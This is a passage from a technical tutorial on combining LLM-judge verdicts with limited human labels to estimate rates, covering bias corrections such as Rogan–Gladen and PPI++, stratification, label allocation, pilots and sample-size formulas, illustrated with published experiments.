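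Many judges give grades or scores instead of a yes or no, and a single λ may be too crude for them. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that rated items 1, 2 or 3 when the true average quality of the top group was as high as 9. PPI and PPI++ still gave valid intervals, but estimating the average human rating separately at each judge score gave narrower ones. Rogan–Gladen extends to several grades if the evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that avoided extreme grades put about 312 of 1,000 papers in the "weak accept" class, when the true number was 250. The correction reduced the estimate to about 265. The table needs enough labels in every grade, which is hard when some grades are rare.

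### When human labels alone are more precise

Lee and colleagues also asked whether an evaluator with a fixed number of human labels should use them to correct a judge's verdicts or report the rate from the human labels alone. They tested seven judges on comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The corrected estimate was no more precise than the human labels alone for any of the seven judges, even assuming unlimited free verdicts. Yet Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone in large samples.

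These results concern different corrections, so they don't conflict. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, from the share of the 144 violations it caught and the share of the 456 clean outputs it passed. It doesn't use the fact that 144 of the 600 outputs, or 24%, were violations. PPI++ also uses that 24% as direct evidence about the violation rate. If the judge is useless, PPI++'s λ falls to zero and the estimate is 24%. Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1/J rises as the judge gets worse, when it should fall.

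Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human is above 0.71. As λ increases from zero, the variance falls until λ reaches its best value, then rises again, returning to its value at zero when λ is twice the best value. Rogan–Gladen's weight is 1/J, so 1/J must be less than twice the best λ, which is equivalent to the condition on the correlation.

The example's judge passes with 0.76, but the judge in the first section, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 88%, would fail with 0.68. At a prevalence of 25%, 600 human labels alone give a margin of ±3.5 points. Combining them with that second judge's verdicts widens the margin to ±3.7 points with Rogan–Gladen but narrows it to ±2.5 with PPI++.

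According to Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen helps only if a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is right more than 85.4% of the time. A judge just above that threshold is accurate enough only when the prevalence is close to 50%. If the judge is right 90% of the time, Rogan–Gladen helps at prevalences from about 17% to 83%. Rare behaviours, which safety evaluators often care about most, fall outside that range.

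Whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini failed on Chatbot Arena but met the condition on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers, when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Arena labels are the votes of individual users, who often disagree about which answer is better, so even an excellent judge may not correlate strongly with them. Of the seven judges, stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the threshold, and newer models may pass it on some tasks.

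Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on more recent Arena votes from three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pairing. They kept a random 10% of the votes as labels, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with each of two judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate had average widths of 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are too wide to be useful. PPI++ doesn't seem to have gained anything here either, since the usual formula gives a width of about 25 points for 41 to 49 human labels alone. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The guarantee for PPI++ also applies only in large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

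Noise from a correction can also put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the human ranking of six models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels in 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw win rates never gave the exact order, while the Rogan–Gladen corrected rates gave it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates were right in 86% of splits and the corrected rates in only 46%. GPT-4.1's errors evidently had little effect on the order, so correcting them mostly added noise. With 40% of the votes as labels, the corrected rates were right more often than the raw rates, in 75% of splits compared with 61%.

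### A separate weight for each stratum

A single λ assumes that the judge is about equally informative everywhere. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, drop this assumption. Their method, stratified PPI, applies the correction within each stratum and combines the results using the stratum weights:

estimate = Σ W_h × [human rate in h + λ_h × (judge's rate in all of h − judge's rate on the labelled items in h)]

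Suppose the judge is reliable on coding answers but close to guessing on medical ones. The coding stratum gets a λ near 1 and the medical stratum gets a λ near 0, so the medical estimate relies almost entirely on human labels. A single λ for both strata would be too low for coding and too high for medicine.

Stratifying can help even if every stratum uses the same λ. If the judge is too harsh in one domain and too lenient in another, a random sample may include too many labels from one of them, which distorts the correction. Fixing the number of labels per domain prevents this. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with a common λ and proportional sampling, the stratified estimate is never less precise than the unstratified one in large samples. The two are equally precise only if the average human label and the average verdict are both the same in every stratum. In a simulation with two strata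 and a different judge bias in each, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, while the stratified version was much better than both.

They then tested the method on three real datasets, repeatedly drawing a small labelled sample and treating the remaining labels as missing:

- Seahorse contains machine-written summaries in several languages. The researchers estimated how often one system's summaries were fully supported by the source document, using 2,727 examples.
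- AttributedQA contains answers with a linked document, and an answer counts only if it is correct and the document supports it. There were 1,000 human labels and 3,000 automated ones.
- Galaxy contains 16,743 telescope images, and the task is to estimate the share of galaxies that are spiral.

In each case the researchers divided the items into ten equal-sized strata by the judge's score. On Seahorse, when they also gave more labels to the strata where the judge was less certain, 300 human labels combined with the judge gave an interval about as narrow as 600 human labels alone would have given.

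That doubling is probably near the top of what to expect from these datasets. Ordinary PPI++ gives intervals narrower than those from human labels alone by 10% on Seahorse, 20% on AttributedQA and 25% on Galaxy. The largest improvements the paper reports raise those figures to 20%, 30% and 35%. An interval 20% narrower would make 300 labels worth about 470, which is less than double, so the gain on Seahorse seems to depend on the number of human labels.

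*Stratified data*, a tutorial for glide, a Python library that implements these methods, simulates a judge that understates how often a customer assistant makes things up in three regions, most severely in Asia. The true overall rate is 8.4%. The judge's 4,400 verdicts give 3.9%, with a narrow interval from 3.3% to 4.5% that excludes the true rate. The 400 human labels give 7.0%, with an interval from 4.5% to 9.5%. Stratified PPI++ also gives 7.0%, but narrows the interval to 5.0% to 9.0%, which is what about 603 human labels would achieve. Most of this gain comes from the judge rather than the strata, since the human-only estimate is stratified too. With a correlation between judge and truth of 0.60 to 0.65 in each region, the variance formula above predicts about 610 labels.

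In the running example, fitting a separate λ for each of the 24 cells would be a mistake. Each cell has 25 labels, of which only seven or eight are for flagged outputs, so the fitted weights would mostly reflect chance. Fisch and colleagues' guarantees assume many labels per stratum. It would be safer to use one λ for all the cells, or one per domain, and still compute the correction within each cell. A poorly chosen λ reduces precision but doesn't cause bias, as long as the evaluator didn't use the same labels to choose it.

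### Bounds on the judge's error rates

When labels are this scarce, accepting a small bias to reduce noise can lower the mean squared error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. Its method builds on maximum likelihood, which finds the prevalence, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the observed counts most probable. These counts are the four inner cells of the table of labelled outputs and the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs in the rest of the pool. Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood without bounds on the error rates is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

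If the evaluator knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, Shen and colleagues' formula implies that the 600 labels in the example would be as informative as about 14,000. Nearly all the uncertainty in a corrected estimate comes from not knowing how often the judge errs. But a wrong value for either rate biases the estimate, and more data doesn't remove that bias. In the example, setting the false-alarm rate one percentage point too high would lower the estimated prevalence by about 0.9 points. Errors in the false-alarm rate matter most when the behaviour is rare, because nearly all the outputs are then clean outputs that the judge could wrongly flag.

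Nobody knows these rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues use the labelled outputs to calculate a 75% credible interval for each. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the interval contains the true rate with 75% probability. They then search for the best fit only within these intervals. In the example, the intervals are about 87% to 93% for sensitivity and 8% to 12% for false alarms. The unrestricted best fit has a sensitivity of 90.6% and a false-alarm rate of 10.2%, both within bounds, so the estimate is still 24.6%, the same as PPI++ gives. The bounds change the estimate only when the labelled sample and the pool are inconsistent enough to push the unrestricted best fit outside them.

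In the two main tests on real data, the researchers used the method to estimate the error rate of a small language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, and to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. In both tests, the bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++, which is like having 10% more labels. A stratified version, with separate bounds for each band of judge confidence, lowered it by up to about 23% on the first task and just over 30% on the second, compared with the best alternatives. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

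A 9% gain is modest for a method that gives up unbiasedness, and it depends on bounds that are wide enough to include the true error rates but tight enough to have an effect. The bounds also come from the same labels that enter the fit. The researchers say this works well in practice, but their theory doesn't cover it. For the pool as a whole, 600 labels are enough for an evaluator to use PPI++ instead. The bounded method is more attractive for a single domain or model, where there are only 100 or 150 labels and a few points of noise matter more than a slight bias.

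## How should a fixed number of labels be divided among the groups?

An allocation is the rule that divides the label budget among the strata. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels. Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the pool. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives extra labels to strata where the labels vary more. The stratified mean weights each stratum by its size, so it is correct on average under all three, and the choice affects only its precision.

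In the running example, all 24 cells hold 1,000 outputs, so 25 labels per cell is both equal and proportional. In most real pools, the groups differ in size. Suppose four domains hold 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the outputs, and about half the outputs in each domain break the rubric. Proportional allocation of 600 labels gives the smallest domain only 30 labels and a margin of ±18 points. Equal allocation gives it 150 labels and a margin of ±8 points, but widens the margin for the whole pool from ±4.0 to ±5.2 points, because the largest domain now has 150 labels instead of 360. Equal allocation is therefore better for comparing the domains or reporting on each of them, and proportional allocation is better for estimating a single overall rate.

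An equal split is also the safe choice for comparing two groups when the evaluator doesn't know how much the labels vary in either. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) shows that in experiments comparing a treated group with a control group, an equal split has the smallest worst-case variance, and its variance is never more than twice that of the best possible split.

### Labels in proportion to variation

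Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimate for the whole pool. It sets the number of labels in stratum h to

n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

where n is the whole budget, W_h is the stratum weight and S_h is the standard deviation of the labels in the stratum. For yes-or-no labels, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the stratum's true rate.

Suppose a pool has two equal halves with true rates of 50% and 2%, so their standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.14. With 300 labels in each half, one more label in the 50% half lowers the variance of the overall estimate nearly 13 times as much as one more label in the 2% half. Moving labels to the 50% half therefore makes the estimate more precise, though each extra label there helps less than the one before. The variance is lowest when the numbers of labels are in the ratio 0.50 to 0.14, which for 600 labels means 469 and 131.

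| Allocation | Labels in the 50% half | Labels in the 2% half | 95% margin, whole pool | 95% margin, 50% half | 95% margin, 2% half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (here also equal) | 300 | 300 | ±2.9 points | ±5.7 | ±1.6 |
| Neyman | 469 | 131 | ±2.6 points | ±4.5 | ±2.4 |
| Neyman with the two halves confused | 131 | 469 | ±4.3 points | ±8.6 | ±1.3 |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance of the pooled estimate by about 24%, so 600 labels give the same precision as about 790 under proportional allocation. But it makes the estimate for the half with the 2% rate less precise, so it is a poor choice for an evaluator who needs to know whether that rate is nearer 1% or 4%.

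The saving depends on how much the standard deviations differ between strata. If S̄ is their weighted average, then

variance under proportional − variance under Neyman = Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)²/n

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is 0.50 at a rate of 50%, 0.46 at 30% and 0.40 at 20%, so Neyman allocation helps little unless some strata have rates close to 0% or 100%. For the six models in the earlier example, with rates from 15% to 35%, it would lower the variance by less than 1%. For the judge's flagged and unflagged outputs, with rates of 70% and 5.7%, it would move 95 labels to the flagged group and lower the variance by about 11%.

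If the evaluator also uses the judge's verdicts to correct the estimate, as in stratified PPI, S_h becomes the standard deviation of what remains after the correction. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derive such a rule in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*. It takes more labels from strata where the judge's errors vary most. A stratum where the judge is nearly always right needs few labels, even if half its outputs break the rubric. Kim's two-stratum design likewise assigns fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well.

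### Guessing the variation from the judge's confidence

Nobody knows the standard deviations before people have labelled anything. Fisch and colleagues propose guessing them from the judge's confidence, if the judge gives a probability s that each output breaks the rubric. Labels in a stratum vary because each verdict is uncertain and because the outputs differ from one another, so the guess has two parts:

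guessed variance = average of s(1 − s) + variance of s

For yes-or-no labels, this simplifies to s̄(1 − s̄), where s̄ is the judge's average probability in the stratum. The guess is therefore accurate when s̄ is close to the stratum's true rate.

It fails badly when the judge is confident and wrong. If s̄ is 0.99, the guessed standard deviation is 0.10. If only 77% of those outputs break the rubric, the true standard deviation is 0.42, and the stratum gets less than a quarter of the labels it should have relative to the others. Overestimating the standard deviation does less harm. A stratum's contribution to the variance is inversely proportional to its number of labels, so halving the labels doubles the contribution, while doubling them only halves it. In the extreme case in the last row of the table above, the evaluator believes that the 50% half is the one with little variation, and the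 variance is more than twice that of proportional allocation and about 1.5 times that of a simple random sample.

This makes allocation more fragile than grouping, which needs only a roughly correct ranking, because the allocation rule takes the judge's probabilities at face value. Fogliato and colleagues found this when they estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on many classification tasks. Three datasets had quite different results:

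- On Stanford Cars, Neyman allocation helped a lot, because the model made few errors when it was confident and proportional allocation spent too many labels on those images.
- On Dmlab Frames, the strata varied by similar amounts, so the two allocations were nearly the same.
- On Pascal VOC 2007, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the stratum with confidence near 1, where the model's accuracy in fact varied considerably.

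Across the tasks, Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise than a simple random sample. It consistently matched or beat one when the researchers used recalibrated confidence scores from a stronger model. But the recalibration used labels for half of each dataset, and an evaluator with 600 labels for 24,000 outputs doesn't have that many. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when the scores are well calibrated.

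Fisch and colleagues had mixed results with their own rule. On the galaxy images, allocating by confidence narrowed the intervals by about another ten percentage points. They also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred a version of GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, using the average of ten verdicts from Gemini Ultra as the confidence score. In that test, the rule worked with few labels but became "overly aggressive" with more. Averaging repeated verdicts measures how consistent the judge is, so the score can show high confidence even when the judge keeps making the same mistake.

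As safeguards, Shen and colleagues set a minimum for the guessed variance in their version of the rule and give every stratum a minimum number of labels.

### A test with every label already known

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each of these refinements adds, using four datasets in which people had already judged every item. They hid the human labels, let each method reveal a limited number, compared its estimate with the average of all the labels, and repeated this thousands of times.

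| Dataset | Items | What people judged | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs of answers | Which answer is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 pairs | Which answer is better | The same two |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs | Which answer is better | The same two |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic attribution score |

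The tests on Chatbot Arena estimated both an average preference and a difference between two groups of opponents. With two judges, the three preference datasets therefore gave eight test cases, and AttributedQA added 19. In the main tests, people labelled a quarter of the items, or 250 per question-answering system. The reference method divided the items into ten bins by judge score, allocated the labels in proportion to bin size and took the stratified mean. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four types of task, each group had its own ten bins.

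Most of the benefit came from grouping the items into bins by score. Compared with sampling that ignored the scores, the reference method lowered the MSE by 7% to 38% on the preference datasets and by roughly a third to two-thirds on AttributedQA. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores among the items, so it came from the information in the scores and not from grouping alone.

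With the score bins in place, correcting the estimate with the judge's scores helped little. The best linear correction, with coefficients that the researchers calculated from the complete human labels, lowered the MSE by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. A real evaluator has to estimate the coefficients, and estimating them separately for each stratum raised the MSE by 3% to 9% on the preference datasets. Without score bins, the same kind of correction lowered the MSE on those datasets by 5% to 38%, almost exactly as much as the bins did, because both use the same information.

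Ten bins per group can be too many when there are few labels. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten bins in each of the four groups made 40 strata, 30 of which got only two labels. Five bins per group gave a slightly lower MSE with the Qwen judge. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bins, or fewer when labels are scarce.

### When confidence-based allocation helps and when it does harm

Liu and colleagues then kept the ten bins and the stratified mean but allocated the labels by judge confidence, using the rule from Fisch and colleagues. This lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. The changes ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. On the preference datasets the changes were small, from a 7.1% decrease to a 3.9% increase.

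RTR-2 had the largest gain. In each of its five lowest-scoring bins, the human labels were all the same, so a couple of labels per bin would have been enough. Proportional allocation put half the labels in these bins. The judge's low scores correctly indicated little variation there, and the confidence-based rule moved those labels to bins where the verdicts differed.

Post + reranking, the system with the largest loss, had scores of almost exactly 1 in its top bin, yet people accepted only 77% of the answers there. The rule cut the number of labelled answers in that bin from 25 to five out of 100, which increased the bin's contribution to the variance more than sixfold.

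The judge may have been so confident about this system because the system used the same judge, AutoAIS, to rerank its candidate evidence. Evidence selected this way has a high AutoAIS score whether or not a person would accept it. The only other system that reranked by AutoAIS had the second-largest loss, with an MSE 51% higher than under proportional allocation. Evaluators should probably expect the same problem with any model whose developers have tuned it against the judge. Fisch and colleagues warn that such tuning can make a judge's bias much worse.

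An evaluator can limit the damage by making the judge's probabilities less extreme. Liu and colleagues tested flattening the probabilities, so that 0.80 became about 0.67, and sharpening them, so that 0.80 became about 0.94. Flattening lowered the MSE in 20 of the 27 cases, mostly by moving the allocation closer to proportional, while sharpening raised it in 26.

If the researchers had known every standard deviation, however, the best allocation would have lowered the MSE by 8% to 69% on AttributedQA, by 8% to 11% on HelpSteer3, and by only 1% to 3% on the other two datasets. Smaller budgets leave less room for such gains, partly because each bin needs at least two labels. Judging from the published figures, when only 5% of the answers had labels, allocating by confidence changed the MSE by −29% to +28% across the 19 systems. The running example has labels for 2.5% of its pool, so it is closer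 to that case than to the main tests.

### Learning the variation from a pilot

The evaluator can label a small first batch, called a pilot, and use the variation in it, rather than the judge's confidence, to allocate the remaining labels. However, small batches give poor estimates of variation.

Yamin's theory suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations for comparing two groups with n observations in total, or about 70 labels out of 600. In the pool with two equal halves, that means about 35 labels in each. The pilot would find no positives in the half with a 2% positive rate about half the time. When that happened, the half's estimated standard deviation would be zero, and Neyman's formula would give it none of the remaining labels. With 24 cells, the pilot would have only three labels per cell. At a true rate of 25%, all three labels in a cell agree 44% of the time, so ten or eleven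 cells would typically appear to have no variation.

Yamin simulated such pilots using data from four field experiments. With 30 pilot observations, treating the estimated standard deviations as exact gave an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because some group could end up with no observations in the main round. The variance under equal allocation was never more than 5.6% above the lowest possible. Yamin proposes calculating a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and moving away from an equal split only as far as the intervals justify. For two groups, this means putting the midpoints of the intervals into Neyman's formula.

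Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculate when an equal split gives a more precise estimate than a split based on a small pilot. For two groups with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the equal split is more precise whenever the ratio of the standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. Yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, but as a rough guide, rates of 15% and 50% give a ratio of 0.71, so even for groups that differ this much, an equal split could be more precise than one based on a pilot of 20.

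### Reusing the pilot's labels

The pilot's labels come out of the same budget, so the evaluator will want to include them in the final estimate. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, with a pilot of a fifth of the budget (50 of the 250 labels per question-answering system):

- *Completion* uses the pilot labels only for the items they belong to, and estimates all the other items from the later labels. It is unbiased but wasteful, because the pilot is 20% of the labels and only 5% of the answers. With proportional allocation throughout, its MSE was about 19% higher than if there had been no pilot.
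- *Composite* averages the pilot's result with the completion estimate, using weights that the evaluator fixes before seeing any labels. It is also unbiased, and with proportional allocation it loses nothing.
- *Pooling* simply averages all the labels in each stratum. It is biased if the pilot's results determine how many more labels the stratum gets.

Suppose a stratum has a true rate of 10% and the evaluator first labels a pilot of ten outputs. If none are positive, the evaluator stops and records a rate of 0%. Otherwise, the evaluator labels 90 more. The average estimate over many repetitions is 6.9% rather than 10%, because the extra labels dilute pilots that are too high but are never added to pilots with no positives. In the tests, the bias for a whole system reached 1.83 percentage points.

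Pooling still had the lowest MSE of the three in most cases, because its smaller variance outweighed the bias. When the pilot determined the later allocation on AttributedQA, pooling beat the proportional reference for 14 of the 19 systems, composite did so for one, and completion for none.

Allocating the later labels by judge confidence, without looking at the pilot's results, beat the reference for 17 of the 19 systems under pooling and had a lower MSE than the pilot-based allocation for all 19, so the improvement didn't come from the pilot's results. The evaluator could therefore do all the labelling in one round, spreading a fifth of the labels proportionally and allocating the rest by confidence. Spreading that fifth proportionally cut the largest loss from 71.7% to about 25%, while the largest gain stayed at about half.

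Liu and colleagues found the pilot useful only when they averaged the number of later labels it gave each stratum with the number from a steadier rule. The table compares the results with those from allocating the later labels by judge confidence alone. All the results use pooling.

| Allocation of the later labels | Systems with lower MSE | Median change in MSE | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
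| Judge confidence alone | (reference) | (reference) | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| Pilot alone | 0 of 19 | +9.6% | 75.2% to 91.2% |
| Halfway between pilot and proportional | 8 of 19 | +1.6% | 92.2% to 94.0% |
| Halfway between pilot and judge confidence | 17 of 19 | −7.4% | 88.1% to 93.5% |

Of these allocations, the one halfway between the pilot-based and judge-confidence allocations was best for MSE, probably because the pilot can reveal variation that doesn't show in the judge's scores. But the 19 systems answered the same questions and were scored by the same judge, so they are far from 19 independent tests. On the preference datasets, the same mixture improved on judge confidence alone in only one of eight cases.

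The last column shows a more serious problem. With the best mixture, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from pooling's bias, which shifts the intervals away from the true value. The intervals are also often too narrow, even with an unbiased method. For composite estimates with a pilot-based allocation, the estimated variance was correct on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. Most samples gave too small an estimate and a few gave a very large one, which happens easily when a stratum has only a few labels and they usually agree. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy interval should therefore fix the allocation before labelling and avoid very small strata.

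### Selecting outputs one at a time

Active statistical inference gives each output its own probability of selection instead of using strata, with higher probabilities where the judge is less certain. To keep the estimate unbiased, the analyst divides each selected output's contribution by that probability, so an output with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times if it is selected. If the judge is confident but wrong about even one such output in the sample, the estimate can shift substantially.

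Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, reduce this risk by mixing the active probabilities with uniform ones, depending on how reliable the judge's uncertainty seems. They designed the method to do no worse than uniform sampling.

Uniform sampling is a weak baseline because it ignores the judge's scores when choosing outputs. Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to their datasets and found that it had a lower MSE than its own uniform version for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems. It had a lower MSE than proportional allocation over ten score bins for only four systems, while an earlier active method, with a cap on the number of labels, did so for seven. On the preference datasets, the robust method never beat proportional allocation. It also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the 250-label budget in about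 48% of runs. Accounting for these extra labels didn't change the number of systems for which it had the lower MSE.

This is probably partly because the active methods select or reject each output separately, so chance still affects the mix of scores in the sample, whereas stratification fixes that mix in advance. When Liu and colleagues used active selection within the score bins and kept the number of labels per bin proportional, the MSE on AttributedQA was at best about 5% lower than with random selection within the bins.

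### Choosing the best model

These comparisons measure the error in each system's own score, but evaluators often want to know which system is best. Liu and colleagues estimated the scores of all 19 question-answering systems together, with 250 labels each, and checked how often the system with the highest estimate was truly the best. Proportional allocation over the score bins identified the best system in 99.07% of runs. Confidence-based allocation, which had lowered the MSE for 13 of the systems, did so in 97.21%. The gap was wider with fewer labels. At 100 per system, the rates were 89.9% for proportional allocation and 85.8% for confidence-based allocation.

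The results for individual systems explain most of this. The best system was RTR + reranking, the other system that used AutoAIS to choose its evidence. People accepted its answers 71.4% of the time. Confidence-based allocation had raised its MSE by 51%, so its estimate fell below another system's more often. The improvements for the other systems did little to compensate, because many of those systems were never close to the top.

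The samples for different systems also shared questions, so some of the error cancelled when comparing two systems. Under confidence-based allocation, the systems' errors moved together less, which accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average error variance of pairwise differences. When comparing the top system with the two closest to it, the larger errors in the individual scores mattered more.

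Some of the pilot methods did better. One averaged the pilot's allocation with the confidence-based one and pooled the labels. It picked the best system in 99.40% of runs and put 5.99% of pairs of systems in the wrong order, against 6.68% for proportional allocation, but it was slightly worse at finding the top three. Its gain of a third of a percentage point in picking the best system hardly justifies a second round of labelling. An evaluator comparing six models would be safer using proportional allocation over each model's score bins, with the same number of labels for every model, especially if any of the models' developers may have used the judge in training.

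## How many human labels does it take to calibrate a judge?

The number of labels needed depends on what the evaluator will use them for. A sample large enough to correct a prevalence estimate can be far too small to measure how many violations the judge misses.

### Measuring the judge's error rates

Sensitivity depends only on outputs that truly break the rubric. Suppose people label 80 random outputs, 20 of them break the rubric, and the judge flagged 18 of those. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values by computing the standard error at each candidate true rate instead of at the observed one. It contains every rate q that satisfies

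|observed rate − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/m)

where m is the number of labelled positives. For 18 of 20, it runs from about 70% to 97%. The judge might therefore miss 3% of violations or 30%.

In the illustrative results for the 600 labels, the judge caught 130 of 144 violations, also about 90%, with an interval of 84% to 94%. It correctly cleared 411 of 456 non-violations, which gives an interval of 87% to 93% for specificity. The rarer class nearly always has the wider interval, so it determines how many labels the evaluator needs. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 positives, and the table shows how many random labels it takes to find them.

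| Prevalence | Positives in 100 random labels | Random labels to find 20 positives | Random labels to find 138 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 80 | about 550 |
| 10% | 10 | 200 | about 1,400 |
| 5% | 5 | 400 | about 2,800 |
| 1% | 1 | 2,000 | about 13,800 |

Positives are also scarce when the evaluator wants separate error rates for each model or cell. A cell's 25 labels contain about six positives, and even if the judge caught all six, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 61% to 100%.

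### Correcting a rate with the error rates

An evaluator who only wants a corrected prevalence doesn't need to know both error rates equally well. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which corrects the judge's rate using its sensitivity and specificity:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the judge's rate over N outputs, θ is the corrected prevalence, and se and sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of outputs that people labelled positive and clean. The first term is the noise in the judge's rate, which nearly vanishes when the judge scores many outputs. The other two terms come from uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity.

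In the running example, the formula gives a margin of ±3.0 points. About three-quarters of the uncertainty from the labels comes from specificity, even though it was estimated from 456 labels and sensitivity from only 144. This is because an error in specificity affects the 75% of outputs that are clean, and an error in sensitivity affects only the remaining 25%. The shortage of positives therefore adds much less uncertainty here than it does to the sensitivity estimate.

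Lee and colleagues also say that about 200 labels, half of them positive, give an interval narrower than ten percentage points for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that flags 30% of outputs. This is too optimistic as a general planning figure. The corrected prevalence in their example is exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even with the cut-off, their interval formula gives a width of about 13 points at 200 labels, and getting below ten points takes about 360 labels. That is 180 per class, so the published figure may be a number per class. If the same judge flagged 50% of outputs, for a corrected prevalence of 33%, the variance formula would require about 880 labels.

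The next table shows how many randomly drawn labels are needed for a margin of ±5 points, the same ten-point width. PPI++ is the correction that chooses how much weight to give the judge to minimise the variance.

| Judge | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70%, prevalence 33% | 340 | 730 | 230 |
| The running example's judge | 280 | 210 | 120 |

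With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen takes twice as many labels as ignoring the judge altogether.

### Dividing the labels between positives and clean outputs

The 880 labels in the previous calculation were half positive and half clean, while the 730 in the table came from a random sample. Lee and colleagues propose a rule for doing better than an equal split:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − sp)/(1 − se))

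The rule assigns more labels to the class that is more common and to the class on which the judge errs more often. For the weaker judge, it gives 1.7 clean outputs per positive and reduces the total from 880 labels to about 745. But a random sample, with two clean outputs per positive, needs slightly fewer. The rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero, and this judge wrongly flags 30% of clean outputs. The exact optimum is about three clean outputs per positive, which requires about 700 labels.

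If the judge errs equally often on both classes, the best ratio is the one in the pool, which random sampling already gives. In the running example, the best ratio is about 3.0 and the random sample has 3.2, so targeting classes would gain almost nothing.

Targeting is also awkward because nobody knows an output's class before a person has labelled it. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for instance, ten outputs from each class, estimate the error rates from it, and then apply the rule. The evaluator still has to find the outputs, and there are three ways to do it:

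- Label random outputs until the scarcer class is full. At a prevalence of 24%, finding 300 positives takes about 1,250 labels. The evaluator has then paid for 950 clean labels and might as well use them all.
- Draw by the judge's verdict. This finds positives quickly, but the analyst then has to apply the stratum weights to the error rates.
- Draw by something other than the verdict, such as prompts known to provoke the behaviour. This works only if the judge catches those violations as often as it catches the ones in the pool.

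### Correcting a rate with the judge's correlation

Kim gives a simpler formula for methods like PPI++. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, and let R² be the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If the judge scores N outputs and people label n of them at random, then Kim's formula simplifies to

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

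The judge explains a share R² of the variation in the labels, and for that share the sample is effectively all N outputs. For the rest, only the n human labels count. Solving for n gives

n = (1 − R²)/(1/n* − R²/N)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. The evaluator needs 65 human labels with 2,000 judged outputs, and about 92 with 400. The number never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60, however many outputs the judge scores.

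The judge in the running example has an R² of 0.57. With 24,000 judged outputs, about 260 human labels would give the same precision as 600 human labels without the judge. Judging more outputs could lower that number only to 258. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, found in simulations with 50 labels that the benefit of judging more outputs levelled off once there were 10 to 20 times as many judged outputs as labels.

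An evaluator who knows roughly how good the judge is can work out R² without a pilot:

R² = (se + sp − 1)² × θ(1 − θ)/(p(1 − p))

The table below shows how much the saving depends on prevalence. In every row, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it agrees with people on 90% of outputs.

| Prevalence | R² | Labels needed to match 100 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
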